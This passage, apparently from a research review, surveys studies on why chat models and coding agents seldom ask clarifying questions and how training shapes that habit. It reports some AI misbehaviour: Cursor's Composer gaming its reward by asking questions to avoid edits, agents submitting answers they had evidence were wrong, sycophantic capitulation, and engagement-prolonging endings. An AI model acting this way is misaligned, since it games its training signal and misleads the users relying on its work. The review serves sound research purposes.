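| GPT-3.5 Instruct (older training method) | 29.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
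| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral after preference training as well | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes grounding. The two Mistral rows only partly support this. Follow-up questions fell by four points, but the margins of error overlap. Acknowledgements rose well past the human rate, and clarifications, the most important kind of question for an agent, nearly doubled from a very low rate.

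Their evidence that preference training affected when the model asked questions is stronger than their evidence that it affected how often. They saved ten versions of Mistral during each stage of training and used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model's questions came in the same places as people's. Kappa is 0 when two parties agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement didn't change with more supervised fine-tuning, but it fell steadily with more preference training, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three acts.

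The ten snapshots all came from one training run, though, so they are not independent experiments. The researchers also began preference training from the supervised version that agreed best with people, so some decline was likely whatever they did next. Their case is stronger because they saw the same pattern in a separate family of models, whose developers had used ratings by real people. In these models, grounding acts became 7 per cent less frequent after one method of preference training and 12 per cent less frequent after DPO, while agreement with people fell by 39 and 43 per cent respectively.

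They also searched the preference data for questions. In UltraFeedback, the set they had used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of rejected ones. This is the most direct sign that the data are biased against asking. But an AI model, not people, rated the replies in UltraFeedback, and the search counted every kind of question, including rhetorical ones and offers of more help.

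### What users do when models don't ask

The conversations in *Grounding Gaps* were between crowd workers, and the models only played a part in them. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied records of real use in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They had GPT-4o-mini label turns from two sets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and Bing Chat, and from MultiWOZ, in which one person, playing the assistant, helped another with bookings and similar tasks.

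In the study's headline result, the chatbots were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up. Those humans were the chatbots' own users, who have more reason to ask things. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ sought or offered clarification in about 2 per cent of their turns, the same share as the chatbots. They may have needed to clarify less often, since a hotel booking has only a few details to settle, but their rate is still a reason not to treat "three times" as the gap between a chatbot and a human assistant.

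Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3 per cent with a human assistant. In WildChat, 10.7 per cent of returning users' sessions began with a reworded or corrected version of a request from the previous half hour, presumably because the first attempt had gone badly. Problems also tended to continue. Attempts to put something right made up 12 per cent of opening messages, but 30 per cent of messages that came directly after another such attempt.

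The chatbots gave more than the user had requested, rather than asking a question, in 45 per cent of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5 per cent. In chat, a reply that covers three possible meanings sometimes saves a question, because the user can skip the parts that don't apply. An agent asked to delete files can't do the same, because acting on all three readings could delete files the user wanted to keep.

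The RIFTS test uses 1,740 opening messages, which were chosen because a trained program had correctly predicted from each one how the user's next turn would go. Some messages needed no clarifying question, such as a request to convert between data types in a programming language. Others left a great deal open, such as "I need to remove a heart". Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini responded appropriately in 96 per cent of the cases that needed no question and about 2 per cent of those that needed one.

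The researchers used the program's predictions to decide which messages should carry an added instruction to ask a question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score to 54 per cent, when no model had previously scored above 27. A separate component that judges only when to ask can therefore improve results substantially without any change to the model that writes the question.

A user can also leave out details at first and supply them later. Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user give one per turn. In one example, the user wanted a total calorie count and gave the details in six pieces. Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four unrelated pastries, revised them as the real facts came in, and finally reported the calories in the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was half of the sum.

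In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) repeated the mathematics part of this test on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. The model solved 92.0 per cent of the problems when it received them whole and 62.7 per cent when it received them in pieces. The missing facts arrived whether or not the model asked for them, so it could have done better by waiting. Its premature guesses caused some of the drop, because they stayed in the conversation and influenced what it wrote afterwards.

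### Vague requests in 2026

Those models are old, and newer ones could have learned to ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with VagueBench, which they built from requests people had sent to a commercial assistant. It has 750 test items, made up of 250 complete requests and two vaguer versions of each.

The running example is the request "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The first vague version, "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", hides the goal but keeps the details. The second, "Help me work on this article", removes nearly everything. A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing detail only when the model asks about it.

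| Model | Asked when the goal was vague (%) | Asked when goal and details were vague (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Every model asked for clarification on fewer than 11 per cent of the vague requests. Claude was among the models that asked most often, which fits Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude to ask, but Claude still answered more than 90 per cent of the requests without asking.

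Zhang, Bao and colleagues see no clear benefit from scale. The percentages for the four open models in the right-hand column rise with size, from 1.2 per cent for one of the 8-billion-parameter models to 3.6 per cent for the largest. But each percentage is out of 250 requests, so the difference is between three questions and nine. These results suggest that size helps far too little to solve the problem, if it helps at all.

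The benchmark counts every answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is too strict when only the goal is vague. Most people who received an article and a request for five bullet points on its economic implications would correctly guess that the sender wanted a summary. Failing to ask also did much less harm in these cases than when the details were missing too. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each answer covered what the user had wanted, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when only the goal was vague and 0.38 when the details were also missing. GPT-5.4 rightly asked for clarification nearly seven times as often in the last case.

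### Is post-training the cause?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues blame post-training for how rarely models ask, because it consists mostly of single exchanges and rewards direct answers. They infer this without testing it. Their main argument is that the ability must already have been there, since a prompt encouraging Qwen3.5-27B to ask raised its rate of asking from about 2 per cent to between 38 and 47 per cent. This shows that the finished model can ask, but they tested no model before post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training made it ask so rarely.

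A rival explanation is that models already tend to answer without asking before chat training, which may only fail to correct the habit. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hewitt and colleagues that models lean towards following instructions even before anyone trains them to. This is probably because the text they first learn from is full of instructions followed by answers, and people who publish recipes or solved exercises rarely ask the reader a clarifying question first.

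One result from Cook and colleagues fits this milder view. They trained Gemma on complete mathematics problems, allowing one answer per problem and rewarding correct ones, which should teach a model to rush. Its score on whole problems rose to 94.4 per cent. Its score on problems given in pieces barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.7 per cent, so the training did no visible harm. However, this method differs from preference training, and Gemma had already been through its developer's post-training, so the damage may have come earlier.

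A model can also come to ask fewer questions without further training. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of conversations with AI companions, found that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. If the model stayed the same, something in the growing conversations must have caused the decline.

An experiment that would settle the matter would test one model on vague requests before post-training and after each stage, counting how often it asked clarifying questions when they were needed. *Grounding Gaps* came closest, but clarifying questions were so rare throughout its results that preference training had little room to reduce them.

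### Questions that come after the answer

Chat models seldom ask a question before they answer, though many of their replies end with one, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" A question at the end can't prevent a misunderstanding, because the model has already acted on its guess about what the user wanted.

The single-reply explanation could account for both habits. When a rater compares two replies, one that asks a clarifying question usually lacks an answer, while one that ends with an offer still contains an answer. The offer makes the reply look more helpful, and the rater never has to respond to it. This is a guess, and the UltraFeedback count doesn't help to test it because it doesn't separate clarifying questions from closing offers.

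No study seems to have measured how often models end with such offers. Under *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, a reply fails if it uses tactics that prolong the conversation beyond what the user asked for, such as holding back information the model could give at once. "Come back anytime" would fail by that standard, but an offer tied to a concrete task might pass.

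In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was changing GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe", according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Reddit users had complained that the endings were annoying and seemed designed to keep them talking. OpenAI treated the habit as a fault to correct, but the announcement doesn't show how well the correction worked.

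TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes first turning off a setting for follow-up suggestions, which didn't work. The writer knew that nobody can be rude to a machine, but ignoring each question still felt like leaving a friend's message unanswered. People seem to feel that they owe a question an answer even when they know nobody is waiting for one.

A rater who sees only one reply might also favour one that agrees with the user, which would teach the model to give in when it should object. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues mention in passing that this tendency, called sycophancy, may be related to models' habit of presuming they have understood. They didn't test whether preference data reward agreement, and their count of questions isn't evidence either way. The models that gave up correct answers when a user merely asked "Are you sure?" behaved as one would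 expect if training did reward agreement, but that experiment compared finished models, so it can't show the cause.

### Judging a question by what it leads to

To let raters see what a question leads to, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that each rater answer the model's question and read the reply that follows before choosing between responses. Several raters do this for the same request, each with their own interpretation of it.

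Gwen's message might have come from any of three people, who need speeches for a wedding, a retirement party and a funeral. A wedding speech satisfies one of them, so it scores ⅓. The question "What's the occasion?" scores 1 if the model then writes the right speech for each person. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which is meant to discourage needless questions.

The researchers tried this with simulated raters and short factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which people have marked the ambiguous ones. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well its answers matched what different users wanted.

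| What the system did | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asked, after learning from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asked, with further training on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asked, with further training on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chose whether to ask, with training on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

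Comparing the third and fourth rows is the most direct test of the theory, since those systems differ only in how their questions were judged during training. The systems trained by looking one turn ahead scored four to six points higher than those trained on single-reply ratings. Single-reply ratings improved two of the models a little and made the third slightly worse, so they seem to be a poor measure of which questions are useful.

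The last row is the relevant one for stopping, because those systems could choose whether to ask. A system that always asks has learned only what to ask. With the choice, Llama 2 and Gemma lost most of their advantage over answering at once, while Llama 3 kept about a third of its advantage. Llama 2's decisions to ask matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking equally often but at random.

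Zhang, Knox and Choi reply that the model should ask when the user's answer would help it, so it has reason to disagree with people about when to ask. It chose correctly somewhat more often by that standard. When its direct answer was right, it answered directly 61.9 per cent of the time, against 55.4 per cent for random choice. Deciding when to ask was still plainly the harder part of the problem, since a separate model trained only to make that decision matched human judgements 59.0 per cent of the time and led to slightly worse answers.

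### Rewarding the whole conversation

Other researchers let the model hold a full conversation in training and reward it for the result. Cook and colleagues gave a model up to four turns to solve a problem with a teacher model that had the answer or could check it. The model earned a reward for reaching a correct solution, and the reward shrank the longer it took. Without further help, the model was slow to learn that asking questions was useful.

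They therefore added a stage before the reward stage, which they call Q-priming. When the model gave a wrong answer in the practice conversations, they sometimes replaced it with a question, with a probability of 75 per cent on the first turn, 56 per cent on the second, and less after that. To produce the question, they showed the model the correct solution and had it write something that would draw out useful information. They then trained the model on these altered conversations.

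After training, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when a problem arrived in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer. It had learned this from complete problems, so the habit carried over to a situation it had not been trained on. It also asked more questions about complete problems, but the teacher could still respond to those with a hint, so the results don't show whether the model would avoid asking when a question wouldn't help.

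Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, included the value of a question in the reward. They removed important facts from exam-style problems and kept a list of them. A judge model then gave the model points for each turn.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asked about everything on the list | 1.0 |
| Asked about part of the list | 0.8 |
| Asked about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
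| Answered before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Answered correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answered wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Was still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

On AskBench, the researchers' own test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 33 to 62 per cent correct on problems with missing facts. It obtained every missing fact before answering 68 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, got 57 per cent correct but obtained every missing fact only 12 per cent of the time, so it evidently often guessed correctly.

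A second version of the training added false claims to the problems and rewarded the model for challenging them, so it partly addresses sycophancy. The model corrected every false claim before answering in 89 per cent of cases, up from 19 per cent. But the model also asked at least one needless question in 46 per cent of conversations, up from less than 1 per cent, and it got fewer of these problems right than the version trained only on missing facts.

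This may be because the reward table deducts two points for any answer before the last turn, however good, and every training problem had something wrong with it. The training therefore never rewards a model for recognizing that a request is complete and answering it right away.

### When to ask, or only more often

A fair test of any remedy has to include requests that need no question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues ran one for their own method, DialogGRPO. It maps out in advance the ways a conversation could go, with several possible questions at each point, and scores each question before training begins. Leaving out some details, the score is

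average quality of the final answers it can lead to − λ × number of further questions + a bonus for each missing fact it brings out

where λ is the price of one more question. The model learns to favour whichever question scores best among the alternatives at the same point. The table sets this method beside a simple prompt, and beside the AskBench training, which Zhao and colleagues tried on a set of clear and vague tasks called IN3.

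| Model | Test | Asked when something was missing (%) | Asked when nothing was missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | VagueBench | 2 | 2 |
| With a prompt to ask | VagueBench | 38 to 47 | 43 |
| After imitating good conversations | VagueBench | 82 to 86 | 6 |
| After DialogGRPO | VagueBench | 88 to 91 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IN3 | 65 | 0 |
| After AskBench training on missing facts | IN3 | 94 | 38 |
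| After AskBench training on false claims | IN3 | 100 | 50 |

The prompt made the model ask more questions but did not make it better at telling when one was needed. It questioned complete requests about as often as vague ones. *Grounding Gaps* reported the same result in 2023. A prompt to ask and acknowledge raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions to 42 per cent of turns, 50 per cent more than human supporters asked, but the timing of its clarifying questions matched theirs slightly less well than chance.

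AskBench training also had a downside on clear tasks, though the IN3 figures are shaky. All the rates for clear tasks are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests there were only about eight such tasks.

DialogGRPO learned when to ask, at least on requests like those it had trained on. The version that only imitated good conversations also learned this and came within about six points of DialogGRPO, so most of the improvement came from having suitable examples rather than from the more elaborate scoring. Answers also improved, and on the vaguest requests their coverage of what the user wanted rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

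The skill transferred less well to AmbigQA, which neither model had seen in training. DialogGRPO raised the share of ambiguous questions that prompted a request for clarification from 1 per cent to 16 per cent for Qwen and 34 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The scores that Zhang, Bao and colleagues give imply that roughly two thirds of the trained models' clarifying questions concerned items that really were ambiguous. Such items made up 60 per cent of the part of AmbigQA that Zhang, Knox and Choi used, and if the proportion was similar here, a model that asked at random would have done nearly as well.

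All these methods also trained models with simulated users, who answer any relevant question fully and immediately. Zhang, Bao and colleagues therefore expect their results to be an upper bound on the gains with real users.

They also note that the reward settings control how often the model asks, and that developers should adjust them to the intended use. The penalty λ corresponds to the cost of a question in the cost view, except that the developer fixes it during training, before anyone knows who the user is or what is at stake. If the model was trained with this penalty on requests for summaries and laptop recommendations, nothing in that training taught it that a question is worth more before a deletion.

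## What agent training teaches models about stopping

Chat training mostly rewards single replies. Developers turn a chat model into an agent by training it further on whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, and letting it use tools.

Much of this further training is reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model attempts a task many times in a practice copy of a computer system. A program scores each result, and the training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. For a programming task, the score is often 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run a very large number of them. In the simplest version, the model can't ask anyone a question during an attempt.

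### What a lucky guess earns

Suppose a practice task is to total a shop's sales for March, and the instructions don't specify whether to subtract returned goods. The check accepts only the total with returns subtracted. The agent makes ten attempts. It guesses in eight, four of them correctly, and asks about returns in the other two.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts above the average become more likely, and attempts below it less likely. The full formula also divides by the spread of the rewards, but this doesn't change which attempts become more likely. If nobody answers the agent's questions, those two attempts produce no total and score 0, so the average is 0.4. If a simulated user answers, they score 1, and the average is 0.6.

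| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward minus average, with no user | Reward minus average, with a user who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed right | 4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Guessed wrong | 4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Asked | 2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

When there is no user to answer, training discourages asking a question exactly as much as giving a wrong total. When a user can answer, training reinforces asking, but it reinforces each lucky guess just as much. The eight guesses still lose 0.1 on average, so the model should eventually learn to ask, as long as it asks in some of its attempts. If it guesses in all ten, training has no question to reinforce.

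The check also gives a wrong total the same score as no total. In real work, a wrong figure on a tax return can be much worse than a late one. If the check subtracted four points for a wrong total, a guess would earn −1.5 on average, and stopping would be the better choice even with no user to answer. So the incentive to guess comes partly from the absence of a user and partly from scoring that doesn't penalize wrong totals.

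### Agents that can ask but don't

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the researchers who built CLARITI, measured how often coding agents ask questions. GPT-4o rewrote 500 bug reports from a standard set of repair tasks, leaving out most of the detail. A simulated user had the original reports and could answer questions from them.

The researchers gave each agent either a full or a shortened report and varied the prompt. The mild prompt allowed questions about anything unclear, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. The researchers counted only questions in the agent's first three turns. Agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to, even with the shortened report.

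| Model | Mild prompt: asked when details were missing (%) | Mild prompt: asked when nothing was missing (%) | Strong prompt: asked when details were missing (%) | Strong prompt: asked when nothing was missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
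| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that became both more willing to ask questions and better at not asking them about complete reports. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, while DeepSeek, surprisingly, almost stopped asking.

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of these prompts, although it repaired software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers required questions, it averaged six per task, compared with Claude's four. But it didn't always use the answers. After the user told it which files to change, it still searched for them, as if following a fixed routine. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training is responsible, but they tested only finished models, so they can't say at which stage it acquired the routine.

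When it was required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89 per cent of the success it had with full reports. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, sometimes about details that were in the code.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In Ambig-SWE, the details were missing from the start, whereas Ruth's agent could learn about Owen's unmerged work only by inspecting the branches. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about problems they find along the way.

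They built 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that require an SQL database query. Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42 per cent are missing facts. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but "quick" is not defined. In another 36 per cent, the wording has several reasonable readings. For example, the Middle East can include different sets of countries. The remaining 22 per cent are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

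The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the relevant fact if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, the agent receives the reply "irrelevant question".

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the researchers combined two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that it asks about. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean:

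2 × P × R / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5 per cent.

Each model made three attempts at every task and passed if at least one succeeded. The table compares each model's pass rates when it had all the facts from the start and when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Passed with all the facts (%) | Passed when it had to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Ask-F1 (%) |
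|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
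| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask for missing information. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although each task was missing nearly four pieces of information on average. GPT-5.4 also seldom asked about vague chat requests in VagueBench. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but almost two thirds of them were not about the missing information.

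The pass rates exaggerate the failure somewhat, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. If an agent has a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 14 per cent of the time and succeeds at least once in three attempts 36 per cent of the time, close to Claude's 39.3 per cent on the database tasks. The calculation treats gaps and attempts as independent, which they surely aren't, but it suggests that missing two gaps in five is enough to explain most of Claude's fall.

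When the researchers gave Claude the same database tasks with the simulated human but no way to examine the database, it found 11 per cent of the gaps instead of 61 per cent. An agent that has to ask all its questions before it starts, as in the experiment with Upwork jobs, would miss most gaps of this kind. Ines's agent was better off reading the catalogue before it proposed a plan, but it would probably still need a way to raise problems it found later.

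In eight of the database failures that the researchers classified, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

Several features of the test limit what it implies about ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5 per cent of the time without asking, which excluded the many cases where a sensible guess would do. The simulated human has every fact ready and answers at once, but gives at most one fact per question. If Nadia's agent asked the simulated human its long question about the 41 accounts, it would get an answer about only one detail, whereas Nadia could confirm them all with a "yes". And since every task has gaps, the scores don't measure how often an agent would interrupt a user whose request was complete.

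### Newer models and finished products

Scores have risen a lot since then. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 and GPT-5.4 has 9.7. These scores can be compared with one another, but not with those in the table above, because Scale Labs doesn't specify which measure the ranking uses, and Opus 4.6's score matches neither its overall pass rate nor its overall Ask-F1 in the paper.

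The best models in the ranking now score twice as high as Opus 4.6, but scores didn't rise with every release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored no higher than Opus 4.7. It's also unclear from the ranking whether the leaders ask well in general or their developers trained them on tasks like these, 200 of which are public.

How often an agent asks questions depends on the surrounding program as well as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of task to finished products running on their normal settings. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 7 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5.5, and Claude Code passed 3 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the products came with instructions that strongly discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code, so the model's training was not the only reason it didn't ask.

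The researchers then wrote instructions on when and how to ask, and added a tool for asking. Codex rose to 53 per cent, but Claude Code reached only 15. The instructions that worked best for Codex said it would fail if it didn't ask, and raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the researchers stopped allowing it to settle doubts by inferring answers from the existing code. That rule may be useful in a test where such inferences are always wrong, but an agent that followed it would soon annoy Ruth with too many questions.

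### Rewarding the question

If scoring the final result doesn't encourage a model to ask questions, a developer can score the questions as well. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B this way. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received the fraction of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, four good questions therefore earned 2.2 points, the same four plus six useless ones earned 1.6, and asking no questions earned 0.

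These numbers imply a standard for when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a new question with probability p of hitting one earns on average

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) + 0.25p = 0.65p − 0.1

so it pays to ask whenever p is above about 15 per cent. A busy user might want a much higher standard for small details and a lower one before a deletion, but this reward makes no such distinction.

The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each type. Precision, recall and pass rates all improved, and each version also improved on the type of task it hadn't trained on. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, considers the database-trained version's gain on software the most important finding, since it suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. But both versions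 trained only on tasks with missing information, so neither could be rewarded for recognising that a request was complete.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to train agents that book trains, hotels and restaurants. The researchers used MultiWOZ to build about 25,000 practice conversations with ambiguous requests. The model earned points for marking its reasoning and its question in the right format, and for the question's relevance, clarity and similar qualities, as scored by a second model. It earned no points for completing the booking.

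| Model or training method | Bookings completed (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 25.6 | 8.1 |
| After imitating good conversations | 28.8 | 7.3 |
| After DPO | 45.7 | 5.9 |
| After SpeakRL | 46.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 44.1 | 6.3 |

Better questions led to more completed bookings and shorter conversations. DPO gave a nearly equal result, even though *Grounding Gaps* blamed it, among other methods, for making chat models ask fewer questions. Here each preferred conversation included a question and succeeded, while the rejected one left the question out and failed. The problem with preference training may therefore be which replies the data favour rather than the method itself.

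Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize needless questions and that they tested the model on material from the same collection it was trained on. The shorter conversations make it unlikely that the model was asking a question at every turn, but they don't show how it would handle a request that needed no question.

### Separate rewards for when and what

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried to reward the timing and usefulness of a clarifying question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about financial tables. A user might ask for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

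To measure usefulness, they took a frozen copy of the model and compared the probability it gave to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the agent asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If it asks "Could you provide more context?", the user may just repeat the request, and the gain is close to zero. For timing, the model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and lost 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one.

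All four versions in the next table started from a model that had been trained to imitate example conversations and that never asked questions. Training also rewarded each version for a correct final answer.

| Extra rewards | Asked when the request was ambiguous (%) | Asked when it was clear (%) | Quality of final answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 3.5 | 68.3 |
| Usefulness | 17.1 | 3.6 | 73.6 |
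| Timing | 76.3 | 16.7 | 74.4 |
| Both | 87.3 | 26.0 | 79.5 |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model still asked for clarification on fewer than one in eleven ambiguous requests, even though a simulated user could reply. The calculation with the March sales suggests that this is because training has few successful questions to reinforce when the model hardly ever asks.

The timing reward had the largest effect on how often the model asked questions. When the researchers removed it, two kinds of failed question, counted together, also became about twice as common. In one, the model supplied both parts of what Schegloff and Sacks called an adjacency pair, asking a question and answering it in the same turn, so the user had no chance to reply. In the other, the question merely restated the request.

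The version with both rewards still asked too much. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests it would ask a question on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Most of its questions would therefore be needless. It asked less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, at 5.6 and 9.4 per cent.

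Li and colleagues needed every training request labeled as ambiguous or not. That is manageable for questions about a table but much harder for an agent's work, where the ambiguity may depend on what the agent finds after an hour. They also tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Higher rewards without better questions

A model's reward can rise during training even when the model isn't getting better at learning from the people it questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen2.5 7B on two tasks that required asking for information. In one, the model questioned a simulated patient and chose a diagnosis. The reward depended only on the result. It rose during training, but the new information gained from each question levelled off or fell.

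The researchers then replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown".

| | Correct with the patient's answers (%) | Correct when every answer was "Unknown" (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.5 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 55.5 | 5.5 |

The trained model got more diagnoses right but depended on the patient's answers about half as much. It also stuck to its first judgement more often. Part of this could be real improvement, since a better diagnostician needs less help. But that wouldn't explain why the model's questions didn't become more informative.

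Zou and colleagues attribute the problem to two weaknesses that reinforce each other. If a model is bad at using answers, asking a good question doesn't improve its result, so training doesn't make good questions more common. And if its questions elicit little information, it gets no practice in using answers. Their method keeps the final reward unchanged but shifts credit within each attempt from questions that elicited nothing to those that produced new facts. Across nine tasks, this improved results by up to 60 points.

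*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a smaller loss of the same kind. The model has to work out what an ambiguous expression refers to, which can take up to three questions. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the cases that needed two or three. It still earned a reward of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the best method, so a developer who watched only the reward might not have noticed the problem.

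Follow-up questions are especially important with real people. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), 19 people answered questions from an agent that had to make plans, such as driver schedules, without all the facts. After the agent produced a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. Training a model only with such simulated users does little to teach it that one question may not be enough.

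Making simulated users less patient doesn't necessarily help. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares a model trained with patient users to one trained with users who might leave early. When the models could decide how many questions to ask, both asked too few. The model trained with patient users got about 1.9 fewer answers than when the number of questions was fixed, and the model trained with impatient users got about 4.8 fewer. The latter also had no clear advantage with impatient users.

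### Stopping too early

Training can also teach an agent to ask questions to avoid work. When Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, the reward depended partly on the edits the model made. Composer could lose points for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the rate at which it edited code fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

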